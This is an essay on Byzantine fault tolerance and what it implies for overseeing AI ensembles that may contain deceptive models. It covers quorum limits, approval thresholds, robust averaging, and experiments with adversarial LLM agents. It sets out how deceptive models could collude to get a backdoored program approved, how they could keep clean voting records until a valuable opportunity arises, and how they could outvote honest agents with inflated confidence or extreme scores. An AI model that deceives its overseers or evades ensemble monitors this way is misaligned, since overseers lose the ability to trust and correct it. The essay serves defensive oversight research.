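# What Byzantine fault tolerance results imply for overseeing ensembles that contain deceptive models

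## Byzantine faults and the classic limits on tolerating them

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of computer science concerned with groups whose members may fail in arbitrary ways, including by lying. Its central results give the number of members a group needs to act correctly while some of them work against it. Engineers developed the theory for aircraft computers and now use it in replicated file servers and blockchains.

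The same question comes up when people use several AI models to check one another. An ensemble is a set of n models that receive the same task and whose outputs feed into a single decision. Some of the models may be deceptive. A deceptive model behaves well until it judges that misbehaving will benefit it, so its deception may not be detectable by testing beforehand. An honest model reports what it finds and follows the procedure, though it can still make mistakes. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating bad models as engineers treat malfunctioning computers, and running at least 3f + 1 models to tolerate f bad ones. Whether that is the right number depends on how the 3f + 1 bound is derived.

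### The generals' problem

In the 1970s, a team at SRI International in California was designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. The designers expected to settle clock times, sensor readings and diagnostic test results by simple majority votes among processors. This work led to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which proved that three processors cannot survive the failure of one. A broken processor can report different values to different neighbours, which then take their majorities over different data. Lamport later wrote, in a note on the paper, that people had generally assumed three processors were enough.

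Two years later the same three people retold the problem as a story, largely because Lamport had noticed that problems with stories attract more attention. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, several divisions of an army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. (The generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.) They can talk only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to attack or retreat to the other n − 1, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

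- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

A traitor may stay silent, give different people different orders, misreport what others said, or conspire with other traitors. A component that misbehaves in this unrestricted way has a Byzantine fault. A crash is a much milder fault, in which the component works correctly and then stops. The loyal generals do not know who the traitors are, only that there are at most f of them.

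Agreement and validity are both safety conditions: a protocol breaks them by doing something wrong at a definite moment. Liveness also requires that something eventually happens, in this case that every loyal general reaches a decision. For someone overseeing AI models, a procedure is safe if it never carries out a bad action and live if it does not block good actions forever. A procedure can easily achieve safety alone by rejecting every action, or liveness alone by approving every action.

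### Why three generals cannot survive one traitor

A commander and two lieutenants exchange messages, which we assume for now are unsigned, so a general can claim to have heard anything.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander told me to retreat." Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, since the commander is loyal.

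Now the commander is the traitor, and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal this time, truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, and so must again attack.

But Lieutenant 2 is in a matching position, with an order to retreat and a report from Lieutenant 1 of an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 can't rule out that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, in which case validity requires a retreat. So one loyal lieutenant attacks, the other retreats, and agreement fails. In Roughgarden's (2021) intuitive explanation, an honest party may be able to work out that one of the other two is a traitor, but not which one, because either could be framing the other.

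More talking does not help. Pease and colleagues proved that the traitor can keep up the deception through an unlimited number of rounds. Nor does it help to ask for less precision. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and found the same limit, since three generals who could manage that could use it to agree exactly. (They would let one o'clock stand for "attack" and two o'clock for "retreat".)

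The impossibility result for three generals extends to any number by simulation. Suppose a protocol let 3f generals tolerate f traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating f of the 3f generals. One traitor among the three would control at most f simulated generals, which the protocol tolerates, so three generals could tolerate one traitor. Since that is impossible, no such protocol exists, and without signatures n must be at least 3f + 1.

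Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values received. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives at least two copies of the true order and at most one false report, so both follow the true order. If the commander is the traitor and sends different messages, the three loyal lieutenants relay them faithfully, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same result, which is to retreat if no value has a majority.

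With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what they heard about what others heard, and so on for f + 1 rounds. The number of messages grows quickly. The 1982 algorithm takes up to 120 messages for seven generals, two of them traitors, and up to 3,024 for ten generals, three of them traitors. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found methods that need far fewer messages, but also proved that no method can reach agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the generals exchange.

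### The limit from overlapping quorums

A different argument, based on the quorums that modern systems use, gives the same number. A quorum is a set of members whose agreement is enough to act, and its size must meet two competing requirements.

Up to f of the n members may never answer, so a system that waits for more than n − f answers may wait forever. Liveness therefore requires quorums of at most n − f members.

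Safety requires that two quorums never approve contradictory decisions. Two sets of n − f members, drawn from only n, have to share some of them. Together they count 2(n − f) places, and at most n of these can belong to different members, so the overlap contains at least

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. If everyone in the overlap were faulty, they could vote yes in one quorum and no in the other, and both decisions would go through. The overlap needs at least one honest member, who votes only once. Since up to f members may be faulty, this means

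n − 2f > f, so n > 3f, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

With n = 4 and f = 1, quorums have three members, and any two quorums share at least two. At most one of those two is faulty, so an honest member belongs to both quorums and prevents them from reaching contradictory decisions. With n = 3 and f = 1, quorums have two members and may share only one. If members A and C are honest and B is faulty, B can tell A yes and C no, so the quorums {A, B} and {B, C} can reach contradictory decisions.

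Changing the quorum size does not help the smaller group. If all three must agree, a traitor can block every decision by staying silent. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) justifies the inequality slightly differently. The f members that do not answer may be honest members on a slow connection, so f of the n − f members that do answer may be liars. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f false ones.

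Decentralized Thoughts' *On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n = 3f* (2019) lays out a proof that no protocol, with or without quorums, can guarantee agreement among 3f members when f of them may be traitors and nobody knows how long messages may take. The proof splits the members into groups A, B and C of at most f each. If C has crashed and the others hold the value 1, then A has to decide 1 without hearing from C. If A has crashed and the others hold 0, then C has to decide 0 without hearing from A. In the third case nobody crashes, A holds 1, C holds 0, B is the traitor, and all messages between A and C are delayed until both have decided. B behaves towards A as if it held 1 and towards C as if it held 0, so A decides 1 and C decides 0. Signatures would not prevent this, because B forges nothing and A and C can't compare what B told them until after they have decided.

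### How the limit moves with the assumptions

When message delays have a known bound, signatures allow three generals to tolerate one traitor. Lieutenant 2's lie in the three-general story was to misquote the commander, which signatures prevent. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the orders, see that the commander signed both, and fall back on the same default.

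With more traitors the danger moves to the deadline. A traitor can hold back a signed order and show it to one loyal lieutenant at the last moment, when there is no time left to pass it on. Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, dealt with this by making the standard of proof rise over time. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the protocol step by step:

1. In round 1 the sender signs a value and sends it to everyone.
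2. In round k a party accepts a value only if it carries k signatures from different parties, beginning with the sender's. The party then adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone.
3. After round f + 1 a party that has accepted exactly one value adopts it. A party that has accepted none, or several, adopts the default.

A value that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures. Traitors can supply at most f of them, so at least one honest party signed the value and has already sent it to everyone. Therefore, no honest party can be the only one that knows a value. This argument doesn't depend on the proportion of traitors, so the protocol works for any f below n, even with 99 traitors among 100 parties.

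This gives the honest parties a consistent message, but the message may be false. If the sender is a traitor, they all adopt whatever the traitor chose. In most applications, each party starts with its own input, such as a sensor reading or a verdict, and if all the honest parties start with the same value, the group should settle on it. That requires an honest majority, even with signatures.

To see why, split the group into equal halves, P and Q. Suppose P is honest and holds 0, while the members of Q are traitors who follow the protocol exactly but pretend that their input was 1. P has to decide 0. By the same reasoning, if Q is honest with input 1 and P only pretends to hold 0, Q has to decide 1. Now suppose everyone is honest, P holds 0, and Q holds 1. Neither half can tell this apart from the case where the other half is lying, so P decides 0, Q decides 1, and agreement fails.

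Jonathan Katz observes in the lecture notes *CMSC 858K — Advanced Topics in Cryptography* that agreement is easy once honest parties outnumber traitors, because everybody can broadcast an input and take the majority. The limit for n parties with f traitors is therefore n ≥ 2f + 1. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols that work at this limit and finish in ten rounds on average, however large the group, if the adversary picks the traitors in advance. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) note in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that an honest majority is unnecessary if one designated party hands out and signs all the inputs, so that nobody can invent one. This is little use for AI models, where the input is a judgement the model forms for itself.

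All of these results assume that messages arrive by a deadline. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) drops that assumption. Every message still arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes, so nobody can tell a crashed member from a slow one. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can then be sure of finishing if a single member may crash, even when no member lies.

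The proof runs roughly as follows. A state of the system is open if either decision is still possible. Some starting state must be open. To see why, suppose none were, and line up the starting states from "everyone holds 0" to "everyone holds 1", changing one member's input at a time. The outcome would flip somewhere between two neighbours that differ only in one member's input. But if that member stays silent, the others cannot tell the neighbours apart and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any open state, some order of delivery gets the oldest waiting message through and still leaves the state open. If this is repeated forever, every message arrives but nobody decides.

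This result is about liveness. A protocol can still be perfectly safe but run some risk of stalling, and a protocol that flips coins can finish with probability 1. Dwork and colleagues instead assumed that message delays have a bound that is either unknown or takes hold only after some unknown time. Their protocols stay safe however late messages are, and finish once delays stabilize. They require n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures. Castro and Liskov built a file server on similar timing assumptions and found it only 3% slower than an ordinary one without replicas.

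A designer who is unsure whether message delays will have a known bound can use a protocol that covers both cases. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) describes one that uses signatures and tolerates s traitors when delays have a known bound and a smaller number, a, when they do not, provided that a + 2s < n, where n is the number of members. With ten members, it can tolerate four traitors if the bound holds and one if it does not.

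| Message delays | Signatures | Task | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bound | No | Agreement and validity | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Pease and colleagues |
| Known bound | Yes | Consistent broadcast from one sender | any f < n | Dolev and Strong |
| Known bound | Yes | Agreement that respects honest inputs | n ≥ 2f + 1 | *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* |
| Bound exists but is unknown | Yes or no | Agreement and validity | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Dwork and colleagues |
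| No bound | Yes or no | Agreement by a deterministic protocol sure to finish | impossible after one crash | Fischer and colleagues |

### From generals to models

An overseer of AI models has a simpler job than the generals. In this setting, n models answer the same question, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. Up to f of them may be deceptive, and a human or a short program reads the answers and acts. The models don't need to agree among themselves, and a model that gives one answer to one reader cannot send conflicting answers to different readers. Timing also matters less, since the program can set a deadline and count silence as a fault. These differences remove much of the reason for requiring 3f + 1 models, although a reader who only listens still needs an honest majority, as Sridhar, Tas and colleagues show in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*. deVadoss and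 Artzt nevertheless use the full Byzantine fault-tolerant design, with four models to tolerate one fault and three that must agree before the system acts.

In both cases, the theorems assume a known bound on f, honest members that follow the protocol, and one correct answer.

An engineer can estimate f for hardware from failure rates, and can make failures more likely to be independent by using different operating systems, code and administrators, as Castro and Liskov advise. It is much harder to estimate f for deception, because a deceptive model would also have a clean record. And if some of the models can fail together, perhaps because they share a base model, a single flaw may affect more than f of them. The guarantee is then void, as deVadoss and Artzt concede.

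The theory assumes that honest members execute the algorithm exactly. Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so that honest replicas give identical replies to identical requests. Language models usually sample their outputs, and two honest models asked for a plan or a piece of code will rarely produce the same text. Honest models also make mistakes, and because the theory classes every member as either correct or faulty, those mistakes have to count towards f. An ensemble of four can tolerate only one faulty member, so if one model is deceptive, the ensemble cannot also tolerate an honest error by another.

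The assumption of one correct answer is easy to miss because Lamport and colleagues set the matter aside early on, without trying to define a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That reasoning is fair for attack or retreat, but wrong for a program that contains a backdoor (hidden code that lets an attacker in). Suppose seven models, two of them deceptive, review such a program. Three honest models find the backdoor, two honest models miss it, and the two deceptive models vote "safe". The program passes by four votes to three, although five of the seven models are honest and n is exactly 3f + 1.

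## The case for voting among many models

The main attraction of voting is that an overseer does not need to know which models are honest, only that enough of them are. deVadoss and Artzt argue for it by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, keep defeating developers' built-in safeguards. Mathematical verification offers only statistical assurances about models that sample their outputs, and it scales badly. Large models may also fake compliance with their developers' rules. Since any single model may fail, deVadoss and Artzt prefer a system that still works when one does, much as a rocket with several engines can keep flying after losing one.

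In this design, 3f + 1 models receive the same input and work in isolation. A consensus layer compares their proposals and releases one only if a quorum supports it. This layer can be a short program that counts votes or a protocol that the models run among themselves. Because the models are isolated, a deceptive one can affect the outcome only through its own vote. The models should also differ as much as possible in architecture, training data, hardware and vendor. The Space Shuttle used a similar safeguard. Its four main computers all ran the same software, so one bug could have disabled all of them, and a fifth computer therefore ran a program written by a separate team. A supervisor tracks which models are often outvoted and restarts or replaces them.

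A single monitoring model would be cheaper, but it has no backup if it fails. A human reviewer is too slow for a car or a trading system. Voting spreads the monitoring over all the models and takes no longer than the slowest model plus the time to count the votes. Google's *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus* (2026) describes a similar idea, in which software splits a request into sub-tasks and assigns them to a varied ensemble of models, partly to avoid failures that all copies of one model would share. It is a defensive publication, a document that puts an invention on record so that nobody else can patent it.

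Variety matters even more when models may be deceptive. As *The Case for Mixed Deployment* points out, copies of one model are either all scheming or all not scheming. An overseer who runs seven copies of the most trusted model has the best chance of having no deceptive models, but has no protection if that model is deceptive. Seven different models are more likely to include a deceptive one, but also more likely to include some honest ones. However, voting requires a known number of honest models, and each extra model costs money. Under the 3f + 1 rule, tolerating one deceptive model takes four times the computing of a single model, and tolerating three takes ten times, so it is worth checking whether an overseer really needs that many models.

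### How many approvals are enough

Suppose one honest program collects the answers directly from all n models. A deceptive model then can't give different answers to different recipients, as a traitor among the generals can, because the program is the only recipient. The program carries out an action once k models have approved it, and the designer chooses k.

A bad action can collect approvals from all f deceptive models. If the honest models reject it, it gets no others. The rule is therefore safe when

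k > f.

A good action may have to do without the deceptive models, which can reject it or simply not answer. That leaves n − f honest approvals, so the rule is live when

n − f ≥ k.

A whole number k can satisfy both conditions only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. The same reasoning works for a question with one correct answer, such as a sum, if the program waits for k matching answers instead of k approvals.

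If three of seven models are deceptive, requiring k = 4 approvals works. A bad action fails because it gets at most three approvals, and a good action passes with four honest approvals even if all three deceptive models oppose it. No other value of k works. With k at 3 or less, the deceptive models could pass anything, and with k at 5 or more, they could block everything by refusing. If a fourth model were deceptive, no value would work. Under the 3f + 1 rule, seven models tolerate only two deceptive ones, and tolerating three would take ten.

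Engineers have long used this saving. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) splits a replicated server into two groups of machines. One group decides the order in which to process requests, and needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faults. The other group does the work, and needs only 2g + 1 machines to tolerate g faults. A client accepts a result once g + 1 machines have returned it, because at least one of them must be working correctly. The split saves money because the same ordering software can be reused across applications, whereas every independently written version of an application adds to the cost. Independently trained models are also expensive. deVadoss and Artzt mention in passing that a client can rely on f + 1 matching replies, but they keep 3f + 1 models because, in their preferred version, the models also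 run the agreement protocol.

The higher number is needed again when the system must rule out two conflicting approvals and no single reader sees both. Suppose two servers collect approvals from the same seven models, one for moving a database to Dublin and the other for moving it to Frankfurt. Either move is fine, but making both would corrupt the data. Two honest models approve Dublin, two approve Frankfurt, and the three deceptive models approve both. Each move gets five approvals and needs only four, so both pass even though no honest model approved both. With ten models and k = 7, any two sets of seven approvals share at least four models. At least one of those four must be honest, and an honest model approves only one of the moves, so the two moves cannot both pass.

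An overseer can usually avoid this by sending every request through one program that keeps a log. If relying on a single copy of that program is too risky, for instance because an attacker might take it over, the overseer can replicate it. The copies then have to agree with one another, which brings back the generals' problem, but they only count votes and keep records. The arrangement Yin and colleagues used fits well here, with 3f + 1 counters that need little compute and 2g + 1 models that need much more, where f and g are separate estimates of how many counters and how many models may be faulty.

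Two honest language models will rarely write the same program, so matching answers are hard to get. Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016) say in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* that the standard method of replication inherently requires deterministic software, and anyone waiting for four identical programs might never get them. deVadoss and Artzt suggest either having the models choose from a short list of actions or having one model make a proposal that the others accept or reject. Counting approvals fits the second method, but the models then judge whether an answer is acceptable instead of each producing one, and honest models can judge wrongly.

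### Allowing for honest mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that honest models never approve a bad action. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) works out what happens when they sometimes do. In its example, models review a request to give a read-only service account permission to change a live system. No model lies, and each receives the same evidence, follows the voting procedure and answers on time. The protocol works as designed and a quorum approves the request, but the change breaches an isolation rule that nobody noticed.

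They add two quantities to the count. Let e be the largest number of honest models that will approve the same bad action, and let u be the largest number that will fail to approve a good one, whether because they reject it, abstain or run out of time. The conditions become

k > f + e and k ≤ n − f − u,

which together require n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1. With three deceptive models and one possible honest mistake in each direction, that comes to nine models with k = 5. A more cautious designer could count every mistaken honest model as deceptive and apply the classic rule to the total, but would then need 3(3 + 1) + 1 = 13 models. The extra four would guard against models that give conflicting answers to different readers, which no model can do when a single program collects all the answers.

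The same conditions explain why the backdoored program passed by four votes to three. Two of the seven models were deceptive and two honest ones missed the backdoor, so f + e = 4, which was enough for a majority. Requiring five approvals would have blocked the program. But a good program would then need approval from all five honest models whenever both deceptive ones rejected it, so a single false alarm could block it.

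These limits treat e and u as fixed, but in practice each model makes mistakes with some probability. The usual argument for majority voting is that these mistakes cancel out. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the standard result that if each model is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the ensemble grows. If seven honest models with independent errors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

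Deceptive models use up most of this margin. Suppose three of the seven are deceptive and always vote for the bad action. The bad action then passes if at least one of the four honest models makes a mistake, which happens 34% of the time. The table shows how this probability changes as the overseer adds honest models that are right 90% of the time, while the number of deceptive models stays at three.

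| Models | Approvals required | Honest models | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 34% |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 11% |
| 11 | 6 | 8 | 4% |
| 13 | 7 | 10 | 1% |

The same share of good actions fails if the deceptive models vote against them. So 2f + 1 models is the right minimum if the honest ones make no mistakes, but if they err 10% of the time, an overseer who wants reliable decisions needs nearly twice as many. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes the honest models err independently.

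A cleverer counting rule also cannot remove the need to know how often honest models err. He and Yu prove this by showing that any set of votes the rule accepts could have come from honest models that judged a good action correctly or from honest models that all misjudged a bad one. The rule depends only on the votes, so it must accept in both cases. Overseers therefore need something besides the votes to tell whether the action is good, such as a trusted checker, independent evidence or a measured limit on honest models' mistakes.

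For the last of these, they propose testing the ensemble on cases with known answers and setting k from the pessimistic end of the estimates. The result would typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if anyone updates a model or changes its tools. This is a sensible way to estimate e and u, but not f, because a deceptive model can do as well on the test as an honest one.

### Experiments in which language models must agree

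Several groups have replaced the generals with language models and let them try to reach agreement by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, all the agents announce a number and a reason for it, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as a success if all the honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

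Even when all the agents were honest, they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious, although none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each setting. Games succeeded less often, and nearly all the failures were games that ran out of time. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong result, so in the terms of the approval count, the group lost liveness but mostly kept safety.

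The design of the game accounts for much of that result, so it is less reassuring than it sounds for an overseer, who would usually prefer a stalled system to a harmful one. The instructions told the Byzantine agents that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, so stalling was one of their goals. They also had no reason to prefer any particular number. The stopping rule made stalling easier, because ending the game took a two-thirds vote, or eight of the twelve agents. If the four Byzantine agents refused to stop, a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. The game does not test how often a deceptive model with a different aim, such as getting a particular backdoor approved, would succeed.

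Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and compared the results with the classic limit. That limit, n ≥ 3f + 1, holds here for up to seven Byzantine agents, so a method that guarantees agreement exists throughout that range. Yet even with two Byzantine agents, the honest ones agreed in only 80%, 10% or 0% of games, depending on the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are). With six, they never agreed, whether games lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

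This does not contradict the theorem, which establishes that some procedure works, not that a language model will find it from a prompt. Anand and Pappas supplied part of such a procedure. Before each round, a program sorted the numbers an honest agent had received, removed the f lowest and the f highest, and showed the agent only the rest. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100% in every setting they tested at different temperatures. It also reached 100% when they set the filter for six Byzantine agents and the true number was zero, two or four. This is useful because an overseer will rarely know the exact number. These percentages come from only ten games per setting, but the gap between 0% and 90% is too wide to be chance.

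The filter kept working even beyond the theoretical limit, largely because the attack was easy to filter. The Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the ends of the range and were not told that a filter would remove extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. Attackers that have learned from experience are harder to stop. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one trained insider among three honest agents cut the rate of agreement from 46% to 14%, or to 23% when the honest agents filtered extreme values.

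The practical lesson from these games for an overseer is to keep the models from talking to each other. The agents failed to converge on a shared answer, but a program that counts approvals doesn't need them to. It can collect each answer before any model has heard from the others, which also keeps the models from persuading each other. The results are therefore evidence against the version of the deVadoss and Artzt design in which the models run the protocol themselves, but much weaker evidence against the version with a separate vote counter. They also come from small models, and larger ones may be better at reaching agreement.

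### Weighting votes by confidence

Counting votes gives a model that is guessing the same weight as one that is sure. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that future systems might give confident models more weight. For example, a car in heavy fog would rely more on its radar than its camera. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, built a system of this kind and reported that it worked with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far more than any limit in the theory allows.

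In this method, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, however few they are. In one version, each agent outputs its own confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In the other, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.

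One example is a word problem about fairground tickets. Six agents answered 18, and the probe gave each of them a confidence of 0.005. One agent gave the correct answer, 6, with a confidence of 0.656, and its answer won. Over the whole test, when every agent could hear every other, the version with the probe raised the share of correct agents from 14% to 100% on both mathematics and safety judgements. Stated confidence helped much less, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% in mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions. The layout of the network also mattered. When all messages had to pass through a Byzantine agent at the centre of a star, even the version with the probe got only 29% of agents to the right answer.

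However, the six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and they answered as well as they could rather than lying. Zheng and colleagues also used just ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. The experiment is useful for understanding mistakes because it shows that a group can find its one competent member when the others are visibly unsure, but it is little evidence of how a group would handle deception.

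Confidence weighting lets one good agent outvote six weak ones, but a liar can use it to outvote six honest agents. A single approval can be enough (k = 1), which is unsafe once even one agent is faulty (f = 1). Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* by adding adversaries that gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In one test, four strong models, two weaker honest ones and one adversary worked on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The strong models began with about 75% of the answers right. After the agents exchanged answers under confidence weighting, there was no problem that a majority of the honest agents got right.

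Lee and colleagues have the receiver judge each answer instead of relying on the sender's confidence. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to f of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. After six rounds on the same AIME problems, the honest majority was right 77% to 83% of the time. The method depends on agents being able to recognize a good answer, and Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent could discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

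One of their tests used the same numbers as the earlier worked example, with seven agents, three of them adversaries. The four honest agents were copies of GPT-5.6-sol, a far stronger model than those in the number games, and they worked on another set of competition problems. Before any discussion, all four had every answer right. After discussion, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems with receiver-side scoring and on 10% with confidence weighting. A program that collected the first answers and waited for four to match would have scored 100%, because the four honest agents always agreed and the three adversaries were too few to produce four matching answers. When honest models are this good, discussion can only lower their accuracy.

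Lee and colleagues' attack works on confidence that agents report themselves, so it doesn't show whether a deceptive model could fool a probe. A model can't change a probe's reading simply by reporting a higher number. But Zheng and colleagues trained their probes on right and wrong answers from models that were trying to answer correctly. Their experiment didn't include a model that knows the correct answer and deliberately gives another, and such a model may have quite different activations.

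### Removing models that lose the vote

The Byzantine agents in all of these experiments misbehaved from the first round. Most had instructions to disrupt, some replayed a weaker model's wrong answers, and one had learned to persuade. None could gain by cooperating at first, because every game offered the same small reward, usually control over a number that didn't matter. Agents like these would soon build up a bad voting record. The supervisor that deVadoss and Artzt describe would notice and replace them, and the ensemble would improve over time.

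A deceptive model that waits for a valuable opportunity would leave no such record. It can vote honestly on every routine case and be outvoted no more often than a good honest model. The models with the worst records may then be honest ones that are weaker than the rest or that notice things the others miss. In the case of the backdoored program, the three models that found the backdoor were outvoted, and the supervisor would have marked all three down for it. deVadoss and Artzt give a similar example. Four of a car's five modules identify an object in the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They present this as the system correctly overruling a faulty module, but that is true only if the object is a bag.

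They do suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions, which would let the fifth module stop the car but would also let any single deceptive model block every such action.

Removing a model can destroy the guarantee that removal is meant to protect. An ensemble of seven models, three of them deceptive, is exactly at the 2f + 1 limit. If the supervisor removes the honest model with the worst record and does not replace it with another honest one, three honest and three deceptive models remain. The program then needs at least four approvals to be safe, but the honest models can supply only three.

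## The case for robust averaging, from federated learning

An overseer can limit how far any one model can move the result instead of removing suspect models. This is easiest when the models answer in numbers, such as an estimate between 0 and 1 of how risky an action is. Most research on this approach comes from federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate machines, such as phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to all the machines. Each machine uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and returns this update as a list of numbers. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

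The server can't see the machines' data, so it can't check their updates directly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest machine can set the average to any value. Suppose an attacker controls one of n machines, knows that the other updates add up to S, and wants the mean to equal U. The attacker sends nU − S, which makes the total nU. Giving the machines different weights does not help, since the attacker can scale the false update to match.

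### Rules that replace the mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the mean. Both handle each parameter separately, so it is enough to describe them for one number per machine. Write the numbers in increasing order as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The median is the middle one (for odd n):

median = x₍ₙ₊₁₎⸝₂

The trimmed mean uses the same filter as Anand and Pappas's number game, dropping the b lowest and the b highest numbers, and then averages the rest:

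trimmed mean = (the sum of the remaining n − 2b numbers) / (n − 2b)

The trimmed mean tolerates up to b liars, where b must be less than n/2. If a lie survives the trimming, at least b numbers are below it and at least b are above it. At most b − 1 of the numbers on either side can come from other liars, so each side has at least one honest number, and the surviving lie falls within the range of the honest numbers. The median is the extreme case, which trims everything but the middle number. It tolerates any number of liars below n/2, and the designer does not need to know how many there are.

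Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It compares whole updates and picks the one that has the closest neighbours. Each update i gets the score

s(i) = the sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates j closest to i,

and the server uses the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a version that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any f below n/2.

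Yin, Chen and colleagues tested their two rules by training a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines. Two of the machines had systematically wrong labels, with 9 in place of 0, 8 in place of 1, and so on. Their updates were of ordinary size, but accuracy under the plain mean fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median raised it to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

The same rules can combine the scores of an ensemble. Suppose seven models rate the risk of an action, and a program blocks the action if the combined score is above 0.5. Four honest models give 0.82, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. Three deceptive models each give 0 so that the program will allow the action.

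| Rule | Deceptive models tolerated | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.49 |
| Median | f < n/2 | 0.82 |
| Trimmed mean with b = 3 | f ≤ b, where b < n/2 | 0.82 |
| Krum, original version | f < (n − 2)/2 | 0 |
| Krum with one more neighbour | f < n/2 | 0.85 |

Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far the deceptive models can move the mean, but they still move it far enough for the program to allow the action. The original Krum does even worse. It compares each score with its two nearest neighbours, and the three zeros are identical, so it selects a zero. Its guarantee would need nine models to tolerate three deceptive ones, and here there are only seven. If Krum counts a third neighbour, it has to compare each zero with an honest score, and 0.85 wins easily.

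If a fourth model is deceptive and gives 0 instead of 0.82, the median drops to 0. The deceptive models are then the majority, and no rule can recover the honest scores unless the overseer has something else to trust.

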